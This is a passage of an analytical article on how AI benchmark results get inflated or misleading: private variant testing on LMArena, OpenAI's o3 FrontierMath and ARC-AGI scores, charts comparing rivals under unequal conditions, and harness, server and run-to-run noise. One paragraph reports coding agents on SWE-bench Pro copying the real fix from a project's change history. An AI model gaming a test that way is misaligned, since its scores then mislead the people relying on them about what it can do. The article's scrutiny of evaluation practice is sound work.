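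Using a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, Messing finds larger gains for 27 variants, of 32, 45 or 56 points depending on the setup. Those gains imply standard deviations of 16 to 28 points, whereas the formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for 3,464 votes, the median number for a model at launch. The larger gains therefore seem to reflect the small sample more than the noise in a model's score at launch, which is why Messing also projects the results to 3,464 votes per model.

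### Luck, better variants and a different model

Real variants differ in quality, so a developer who publishes the best score gains from more than luck. Suppose 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best should be about 45 points above the average variant. On average, 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. Luck adds less than the 20 points it adds for identical copies because differences in quality now mostly determine which variant scores highest.

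Singh and colleagues call the entire 45 points bias and stress that it never disappears, however many votes are cast. LMArena replies that any substantial gain must come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. LMArena's statistical argument is stronger, because the 36 points accurately reflect the product if the developer releases the variant it chose. But Singh and colleagues have a fair point about competition, since a company that tests 27 variants can beat a company that submits only one, even if the second company's variants are better on average.

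A variant that wins more votes may be no better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that another AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment cannot show how much the training would raise a real Arena score. But it suggests that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

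Releasing a different model from the one tested is a separate and worse problem. Had Meta released the experimental version, readers could have complained only that luck had raised its score, probably by 10 to 20 points with a few thousand votes. A fall from second place to 32nd seems far too large for luck to explain, since only nine models fitted into the 38-point gap between the two Aya versions, though the comparison is rough because those models were on the image leaderboard. Buyers could not have learned how the downloadable Maverick performed from any number of new votes for the experimental version.

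### What LMArena changed, and what it disputed

LMArena already had a policy, dating from March 2024, of publishing results only for publicly available models. After the Llama 4 launch, it said that Meta had interpreted the policy differently from what it expected, and that it was updating its rules to avoid similar confusion. When Singh and colleagues published their paper, LMArena announced further plans:

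- It would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants before release, as far as the site's capacity allows.
- It would mark which models it had retired from the contests.
- If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release.

The provisional label offers limited protection against inflated scores. LMArena had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, when the standard error is about 7.8 points. At that point, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 16 points too high. If the early votes still count, half of that excess would remain after another 2,000 votes, when the label is removed. A provider that tested exactly ten copies would gain about 12 points and never get the label.

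Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant permanently, including private ones, and to limit how many a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's plans included neither. If it published every score, the best one could still be partly luck, but readers could take into account how many variants the provider had tested.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about private testing. LMArena answered that its policy had been public for more than a year and that large labs submit more models because they develop more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI, though Cohere had submitted some of them for Singh and colleagues' study. The public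 policy is good evidence that LMArena did not keep private testing secret, but it does not show that every provider knew how to use it.

Another dispute was largely about which models count as open. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena, not 8.8%, because the paper's figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. In the May revision, fully open-source models have 8.9% of the data and other open-weight models have 29.7%, or 38.6% together. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often than others. It said it does so regardless of which company made them, to improve the experience for users.

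### The same luck on fixed benchmarks

Publishing the best of many attempts also inflates scores on fixed benchmarks, because a benchmark's questions are only a sample of those its creators might have chosen. A score of 79% on 500 coding problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points. By the Arena formula, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 3.6 points too high.

The real excess is probably smaller, since variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors in every pair of scores correlate at ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen measured the correlation in 12 families of related open models and found a median of about 0.71. At that correlation, the excess from 27 variants would be about 2 points instead of 3.6. On the Arena, different users test each variant with different prompts, so the errors should be closer to independent.

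Yang and Chen express the same effect as a number of independent attempts. A lead over a rival must be larger to be statistically convincing if the developer chose its model from many variants. Choosing from 27 related variants requires the same lead as choosing from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are. Outsiders cannot measure that similarity when the variants are private, so Yang and Chen calculate, under different assumptions, how many hidden variants there could be before a lead stopped being convincing.

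Most leads are so small that they are doubtful even without hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in which one provider's model ranked directly above another's. They treated each question as an independent draw and found that sampling error alone was enough to cast doubt on 391 of these leads. The other three also became doubtful under some of the assumptions about hidden testing.

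Luck tends to inflate the top score on a leaderboard, even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of problems, found the leader on that set, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500 problems. After adjusting for the smaller sets, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

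They also checked the correction on several benchmarks by choosing the leader on half the questions and scoring it on the other half. The leader's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. Rerunning a winning variant on the same 500 problems would miss most of this error, because those problems happen to suit that variant and would produce roughly the same inflated score.

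## OpenAI's o3: announced scores and the model that was released

Meta published an Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download. OpenAI had similarly announced test scores for its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, then released a different model under the same name almost four months later. The most striking score was just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%.

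### Two scores in one bar

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream and said at the start that it was not launching the model that day. It planned to release a smaller model, o3-mini, around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards, according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, then said that every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

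OpenAI's chart showed 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The o3 bar was dark up to about 10% and light above that. So the announcement contained a score close to the one Epoch AI later measured, but Chen neither mentioned it nor explained the shading.

Viewers had to guess what the two shades meant. A video commentary from that night, *o3*, took the dark part to be a single attempt and the light part to be a majority vote. That is probably right, because OpenAI had used the same shading for its earlier model o1, with 64 samples per vote, as Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* points out. But Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* read the shades as "low compute" (6 attempts) and "high compute" (about 1,000).

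Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, could not tell what explained the higher score. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, commented under the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that the score might reflect extreme compute, tools, the harness, a majority vote or some mixture. According to the post, Glazer had at first expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

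### Why the released model scored lower

Epoch AI suggested that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger harness, allowed more test-time compute, or ran a different set of problems. The change of model is another possible explanation. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 15-point gap is roughly four times the combined standard error. The standard error is about 3.2 points for a score of 25.2% on 180 problems and about 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems.

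| Date | Tester | Model and conditions | FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | December o3, light part of the bar | 25.2% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | December o3, dark part of the bar | about 10% |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | released o3, 290 problems | about 10% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | released o3, high effort, Python tool only | 15.8% |

OpenAI appears to have used the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, which had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the February 2025 version, which had 290. A launch-day thread quoted in thezvi's *o3 oh my* names the November version as the one OpenAI used. On 180 problems, 25.2% is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the same 180 and o3 had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 15.6%. On that assumption, the new problems explain at most ten points of the gap, and probably far fewer, since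 o3 is unlikely to have failed all of them.

OpenAI's own chart is the best evidence that more test-time compute raised the announced score. The chart's two shades both show the December model, presumably on the same problems, but their scores are about 15 points apart. A majority vote could produce a gap that large. Suppose o3 solved a quarter of the problems 40% of the time and never solved the rest. A single attempt would score 10%. If its wrong answers were scattered, as seems likely when the answer is a large number or a formula, a vote over 64 attempts would get nearly all of that quarter right and score about 25%.

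The extra compute may also have gone into longer reasoning. Glazer had the reasoning traces from a high-scoring run of o3-mini and described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking until it found a solution it was confident in.

OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% from the same model with its own harness. Majority voting should not explain the difference, since OpenAI specified the first attempt, but a longer time limit or a better harness could. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the most useful figure for the full o3. It lists the released model at 15.8%, about six points above Epoch AI's result and nine below the score OpenAI announced in December. OpenAI's harness and settings may account for those six points, though the company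 did not state which problems it had used.

OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released o3 for speed (Gülen, 2025). The effect of this change is hard to isolate because nobody outside OpenAI ran the December model on FrontierMath. The effect does not seem to have been large in ordinary use, since the December model's lower score was about the same as the released model's score four months later. A better model tested on harder problems could also have produced the same score, but only if the two changes cancelled out.

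More compute is therefore the most likely main cause, with a smaller contribution from the harness. The released o3 could also score higher than 10%. Epoch AI's *o3* page now lists it at 33%, apparently on a corrected version of the main problem set. Epoch AI's current harness lets a model run Python and use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, so the higher score may come from the larger token limit, the corrections or both.

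All these scores are now out of date. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed the 42% of problems that had errors, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The best score on the hardest tier has since reached 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page.

### The same fall on ARC-AGI

The December livestream also included results from an outside nonprofit, ARC Prize, which tested o3 on 100 private ARC-AGI puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024.

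*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which ARC Prize has since updated with later prices, lists a cost of $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. Paying a person to solve a task cost about $5. The larger run used about 170 times the compute and scored 12 points higher. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones.

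At first, ARC Prize did not publish the cost of the larger run, only the ratio of compute between the two runs (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). According to the *o3* commentary, OpenAI had asked for this omission. Anyone could still estimate the cost by multiplying that of the smaller run by 172, and the commentator did so that night and got about $350,000.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it on the same private set and began calling the December system "o3-preview". ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below o3-preview's 75.7%.

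At high effort, the released model answered only 37 tasks before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this score off its leaderboard because the model had completed too few tasks. The 82% is probably too high, since earlier answers were more often correct. So there is no reliable high-effort score to compare with the 87.5%.

This comparison is cleaner than the one on FrontierMath because the tester and the tasks stayed the same. It still can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of compute, since OpenAI had changed both. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less test-time compute available. Unlike the preview, the released model could also take images as input.

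Training may matter more on ARC-AGI than on FrontierMath. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, but had not trained the released model on them directly. The private test tasks were separate, so this training was practice for the type of test, not contamination. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that practice, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points it added.

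### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it announced its record. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing the funding, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Epoch had asked for permission before the introduction but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, Epoch added a line to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

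OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath benchmark became public in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the funding or the access, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know that an AI company was paying for them. The contract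 allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much, so the organisation bears part of the blame for the secrecy, as it has acknowledged.

This arrangement helped OpenAI even if it kept its promise not to train on the problems. It could test o3 privately and then decide whether to announce the score, while its rivals depended on Epoch AI to test their models. Several commenters on the LessWrong post also pointed out that a company can use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model during development, which can raise the score without training on the questions.

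The holdout set was meant to guard against these problems, but Epoch AI was still preparing it in January 2025, so it could not be used to check the December score. Glazer said then that he personally believed the score was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it. The 10% score is mildly reassuring, though it came from the released model and not the model from December. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in that test, and a model that had memorised them should have done much better.

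Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer OpenAI model, solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those in the holdout. Because the holdout has only 53 problems, that difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points and could easily be due to chance. On the hardest tier, the model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of those in the holdout. These results show no sign of cheating, but the comparison would probably not detect a ten-point advantage.

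### Mostly a labelling failure

There is no good evidence that OpenAI reported a false score. ARC Prize's tests showed that the December system scored far higher than earlier models on another difficult benchmark, and OpenAI later published the much lower 15.8% for the released o3. Some doubt remains about the 25.2%, because no outsider reproduced it and the model that produced it never went on sale.

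Ordinary product changes explain part of the discrepancy. A company may reasonably decide that customers want a faster, cheaper model than the one it demonstrated, and OpenAI told ARC Prize what it had changed. But OpenAI kept the name o3, so people who remembered the December scores would naturally assume they applied to the model released in April.

The worst fault was the labelling. OpenAI published a true score from favourable conditions beside a less favourable one without explaining what either meant. The word "aggressive" gave some warning, but a one-line caption could have stated the number of attempts, the tools and the cost. The light part of the bar made o3 look more than twelve times as good as the previous best model. The dark part made it look about five times as good, which was still impressive and a fairer guide to what customers would get.

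Announcing the score so early made the poor labelling more harmful, because for almost four months outsiders could not run o3 on FrontierMath to find out how much the conditions mattered. As late as September 2025, no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's tests, and GPT-5 had come closest with 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

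Developers can publish a score from an expensive, unusual set-up without misleading anyone if they disclose how they got it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that solved 23 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, a record at the time. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers never saw the problems. Alongside the score, the developers stated that they had used their own tools and set no limit on tokens or model calls, and that this differed from the usual FrontierMath test.

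## Comparison charts that test rivals under different conditions

OpenAI's o3 chart showed results from two ways of testing the same model in one bar. Developers can also report their own model's score under one set of conditions and a rival's under another. Even if every score is accurate, the gap between the bars then reflects differences in the conditions as well as the models.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

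When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported scores of 90.0% for Ultra and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Small labels showed that the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4's was labelled "5-shot", meaning that the prompt contained five solved examples and the model answered each question once. Ultra's was labelled "CoT@32", meaning that the model reasoned through each question 32 times and its most common answer counted if enough of the attempts agreed.

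Google had results for both models under both methods, and it published them in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

| Comparison | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with 32 sampled answers | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.8 points |
| Both with five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| As in the announcement | 90.04% (32 samples) | 86.4% (five examples) | Ultra by 3.6 points |

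So the winner depends on the method. Sampling 32 answers raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. Chance does not explain the change in winner, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the standard error of each score is only about 0.3 points. Google worked out the sampling method while developing Gemini, so it may have suited Gemini better. Ordinary users of either model got one answer to each question, which is closer to the comparison that GPT-4 won.

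Google also called Ultra the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. The test's creators had put that level at 89.8%, and only Ultra's 32-sample score is above it.

The report's figures for the smaller Gemini Pro show the same pattern. With eight sampled answers, Pro scored 79.13%, slightly above the 78.4% that Google's older PaLM 2-L got with five examples. When both models were given five examples, Pro scored 71.8%, more than six points below PaLM 2-L. Other rows were fair. For example, on MATH, a set of competition problems, Google ran its own test of GPT-4 with the same four examples it gave Ultra, and reported that Ultra led by 0.3 points.

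Google disclosed the details of the comparison in its report, but its announcement left out the result it already had from running GPT-4 with 32 samples. Using that result would still have shown a real lead of 2.8 points. The number Google used instead added less than a point to that lead.

### Grok 3 and the missing majority vote

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a competition for American school students. The bars for Grok included scores from majority votes over 64 answers, while the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, showed only single attempts.

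xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) does say in its text that Grok 3's 93.3% was a cons@64 score, obtained at the company's highest level of test-time compute. The next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on the coding test LiveCodeBench without saying how many attempts those took. On single attempts at AIME 2025, both Grok 3 reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high, and the larger one was also slightly behind OpenAI's older o1 at its medium setting, according to Tech Edition (2025). xAI was meanwhile advertising Grok 3 as the world's smartest AI.

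xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company had only copied OpenAI's way of presenting results. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* points out a difference. OpenAI had shown o3-mini-high with one attempt beating o1 even when o1 had a majority vote, so the extra attempts helped the model that lost. xAI gave them to the model that won. Babuschkin's charge fits OpenAI's o3 announcement better, since OpenAI had put an expensive FrontierMath result for o3 beside a 2.0% score for the previous best model.

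xAI might also have pleaded that OpenAI had published no majority vote to copy. That would be a poor excuse, because o3-mini had been on sale since the end of January. The competition has 30 problems a year, and 64 answers to each come to 1,920 requests. An independent researcher soon compiled a chart with majority votes for nearly every model.

By August 2026 xAI was presenting its results very differently. In the blog post *The table was honest* (2026), Onyx Digital Intelligence looked for cherry-picking in the launch table for Grok 4.6 and found none. xAI compared four models on ten benchmarks, gave each rival the best score published by its maker or anyone else, and bolded the top score in each row. Seven of the ten bold scores belonged to competitors.

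### What a coding score depends on

A label such as "5-shot" or "cons@64" describes most of the conditions a reader needs to know for a question-and-answer test, but coding tests have many more conditions. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then edits the code to fix it. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and the rest of the software still works. Anthropic says in its notes on running SWE-bench that the score reflects both the model and its harness.

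The May 2025 launch table for Claude Sonnet 4 compared models under conditions that differed in more than one way. Anthropic showed two SWE-bench Verified scores for its own model, 72.7% for a single attempt and 80.2% for several attempts in parallel. OpenAI's o3 had one score, 69.1%, based on the 477 of 500 problems that OpenAI could run.

Even if o3 had solved all 23 missing problems, it would have scored 70.5% on the full set, still below Claude's single-attempt score.

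The parallel attempts matter more, adding 7.5 points to Claude's score. Developers can't easily take a majority vote on code, because two correct repairs rarely match word for word, so Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the tests visible to the agent and had a scoring model choose among the rest. This is a legitimate way to use a model, and it involved no hidden tests. But Claude led o3 by 3.6 points on single attempts, and by 11.1 if a reader compared Claude's score from parallel attempts with the only score given for o3.

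For its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, Meta fixed the tests for five SWE-bench Verified problems instead of leaving the problems out. According to *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the tests for three of them had rejected even the official solution, and the other two had failed because Meta's servers lacked internet access. Meta took its rivals' coding scores from their makers where it could, so some rivals may have faced the original tests. The five problems could change a model's score by at most one percentage point.

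Changing the harness can move a score much further than that. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study in which the choice of harness changed one model's score, that of Qwen 3.6-flash, by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4-point gap between the best and worst models in a fixed harness. GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of problems through a minimal version of one harness, which asked it directly for the edited code, and 73.4% through the full version. No developer would test its own model through the minimal version, but one that ran a rival in a hastily assembled harness could lower the rival's score by more than any plausible difference between leading models, without falsifying anything.

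A harness can also be too lenient and let agents copy the actual fix from a project's change history, as some did on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, removed that history from its harness, blocked nearly all internet access and reran SWE-bench Multilingual. The score changed by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6, by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, and by 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Cursor had little to gain from publishing the result for its own model. If the stricter harness removed mostly copied answers, as Cursor believes, then even a chart that tests every model in the same lenient harness will favour models that are better at looking up solutions.

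### Server settings and luck

The harness runs on a computer with limited memory and processing power. Suppose a task requires an agent to install a large statistics library. If the server has too little memory, the operating system stops the installation and the agent fails, even though the same decisions would have succeeded on a larger server.

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of the six server settings tested, the most generous gave scores 6 percentage points higher than the least generous, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's summary, Anthropic investigated because its own scores did not match the public leaderboard. Extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes, up to about three times the resources that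 the benchmark specifies. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed.

It seems reasonable to treat a crash as a measurement error and correct it. Capacity beyond that threshold makes the test easier, and a developer who provides it should say so.

Six points is a large difference on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%. The LessWrong post *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, which reports those scores, compared each agent with the one directly below it and found that 24 of the 25 gaps were statistically indistinguishable from noise. The benchmark's maintainers have since addressed part of the problem in version 4.0. Following Anthropic's method, they ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, though this helps only if developers keep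 to those limits.

An agent's score can vary between runs even when the model, harness and server stay the same, because the agent takes a different path each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two harnesses. A model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. If a developer averages many runs of its own model but copies a rival's score from a single run, the comparison could favour either model, because the rival's run may have been lucky or unlucky. A lead of two or three points in such a chart is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

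A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.958), so a chart can use either version if it does so throughout. A chart that compares a new model's score on 2.1 with a rival's old score on 2.0 could be wrong by more than the gap between most leading agents.

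The faulty tests and leaked answers that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 can also combine to distort comparisons between models. In one of OpenAI's examples, the hidden tests for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A model without that memory could write a sensible fix and fail. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's decision, so a handful of such problems could decide which company led.

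### Google's Gemini 4 table, row by row

The autumn 2026 launches used newer tests and generally had more careful labels. On 11 November 2026, Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 compared Gemini 4 Carbon with one model from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on 17 benchmarks. The last column below gives the outside company that ran the rivals' tests, if Google's table identifies one.

| Benchmark | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Who ran the rivals |
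|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Index v5.0 (general) | 59 | 57 | 58 | 49 | Artificial Analysis |
| Vals Index v2.2 (general) | 70.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% | none | Vals AI |
| SWE-sweep (coding) | 9.6% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% | not stated |
| FrontierSWE 2 (coding) | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% | not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.2% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 (computer use) | 77.4% | 73.1% | 71.6% | none | not stated |
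| OSWorld-2.1, offline subset (computer use) | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 76.8% | not stated |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 53.9% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% | not stated |
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a business) | $16,484 | $15,515 | $9,235 | $5,422 | not stated |
| Chartography (images) | 72.5% | 71.0% | 66.3% | 46.2% | not stated |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 (images) | 58.6% | 49.7% | 51.2% | 41.9% | not stated |
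| GraphWalks, longest texts | 96.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% | not stated |
| RiemannBench (mathematics) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% | not stated |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.8% | 63.3% | 59.0% | 43.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| CWE-bench (security) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | not stated |
| ExploitGym (security) | 54.8% | 42.4% | 34.5% | none | not stated |
| SEC-bench Pro (security) | 88.2% | 85.4% | none | none | not stated |

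Carbon beat every rival shown on 14 rows, tied with Astra on one and lost on two. Five of the 14 wins were by 1.5 points or less. In its table, Google does not name the harness for any row, and for 13 rows it does not say who tested the rivals.

Google has usually explained how it obtained benchmark scores in a separate sheet. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, the sheet shows that Google DeepMind took Terminal-Bench scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from a standard harness called Terminus 2, and took Blueprint-Bench scores from Andon Labs, which created the test. If Google did the same for the November table, outsiders ran more of those tests than the table shows.

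Two rows, GraphWalks and OSWorld, use only part of the benchmark. GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links through a very long text, and Google reported only one type of task, on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. Long texts are a traditional strength of Gemini, and Carbon's 24-point lead there is by far its largest in percentage terms. Google also reported only the offline subset of OSWorld, but Carbon lost to Claude Opus 5.5 on it.

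Some of the blank cells do not seem to be attempts to flatter Google's model. Google left the Vals Index cell for Fable 5.1 empty, although Vals AI had already published a score of 67.87%, perhaps on an earlier version of the index. That score is lower than Carbon's, so including it would have helped Google. Anthropic's models also lack three scores in the two security rows that are hardest to fill, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so a security score might have measured mostly refusals.

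Google showed no model from Meta or xAI, and leaving out whole companies is harder to justify. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) had ranked the public version of Meta's model level with xAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, a few places from the top. Meta's and xAI's models might not have beaten Carbon on any row, but a buyer would want to see them compared.

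#### The same rivals in other companies' tables

Fable 5.1 does badly in Google's table but looked better in the September announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose figures the software company Vellum reproduced.

| Test and model | September announcement | Google's November table |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% (OpenAI) | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% (OpenAI) | 52.0% |
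| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% (Anthropic) | 43.3% |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table shows its model Astra leading Fable 5.1 by 1.9 points, while Google's later table shows a lead of 7.1 points. If every company skewed comparisons in favor of its own models, one would not expect OpenAI to report the smaller lead.

The 9.3-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is more striking. Vellum gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each of Anthropic's scores. If Artificial Analysis's score is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The tasks were presumably the same in both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A different harness may have contributed, but it made little difference to Opus 5, another Claude model, which scored 29.0% in Anthropic's tests and 30.0% on the public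 leaderboard, where the harness is Anthropic's Claude Code.

Refusals could explain some of the rest, as with Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 declined 23 of 267 attempts. It scored 85.02% when an older Claude model took over those attempts, and 79.03% when Vals AI counted them as failures. A science benchmark could easily trigger more refusals. A chart needs a note on how refusals were counted, particularly when only one of the models refuses often.

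#### Argon's lead in October and November

Google's tables for two successive launches also allow a rough check on how it chooses rows. In October 2026, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon with a chart comparing it with three rivals across 19 rows. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counted 13 rows where Argon ranked first outright. The Stochastic Parrot is run by AI models and read the scores from an image, so its count may be off by a row or two. Mashable counted 14 top scores among 18 results.

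The November table still gives Argon's scores on 16 rows. Argon beats all three rivals on only five, ties for the top score on one and trails at least one of them on ten. The stronger Claude that Anthropic released between the two charts may explain part of Argon's weaker results, but not all, because Argon also loses nine rows and wins six against GPT-6 Astra, which was in the October chart too.

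Changes in the benchmarks probably account for much of the difference. Some of the November rows may be harder versions that came out after Argon, and Google has good reason to drop tests that several models have nearly solved. Google may also have chosen rows that favored whichever model it was launching, and no longer needed Argon to win once Carbon was on sale. It could largely settle the question by publishing Carbon's scores on all 19 October rows.

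The October chart also left out Claude Sonnet 5.5, Argon's closest competitor on the Vals Index, which scored 67.04% to Argon's 68.90%. Argon would still have come first on that row with Sonnet included, but by less than two points.

### The case for testing each model in its own setting

Developers have a serious argument against running every model in the same harness. Models learn during training to use particular tools and formats, so a harness that suits one can handicap another. Meta says in its Muse Spark sheet that it tested rivals' agents in the framework it used for its own models, which may not have shown the rivals' best performance.

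Treating every model identically can make a comparison unfair. In ScreenSpot Pro, another test Meta ran, a model looks at a picture of a screen and gives the position of a button. Most models give the horizontal coordinate first, but Gemini gives the vertical one first, so Meta swapped the order for Gemini. Without that change, Gemini would have failed most of the questions even if it had located every button correctly. Meta suspected that Grok 4.2 used yet another coordinate system and left its score out of the chart until it could be sure, which was fairer than publishing a potentially misleading score.

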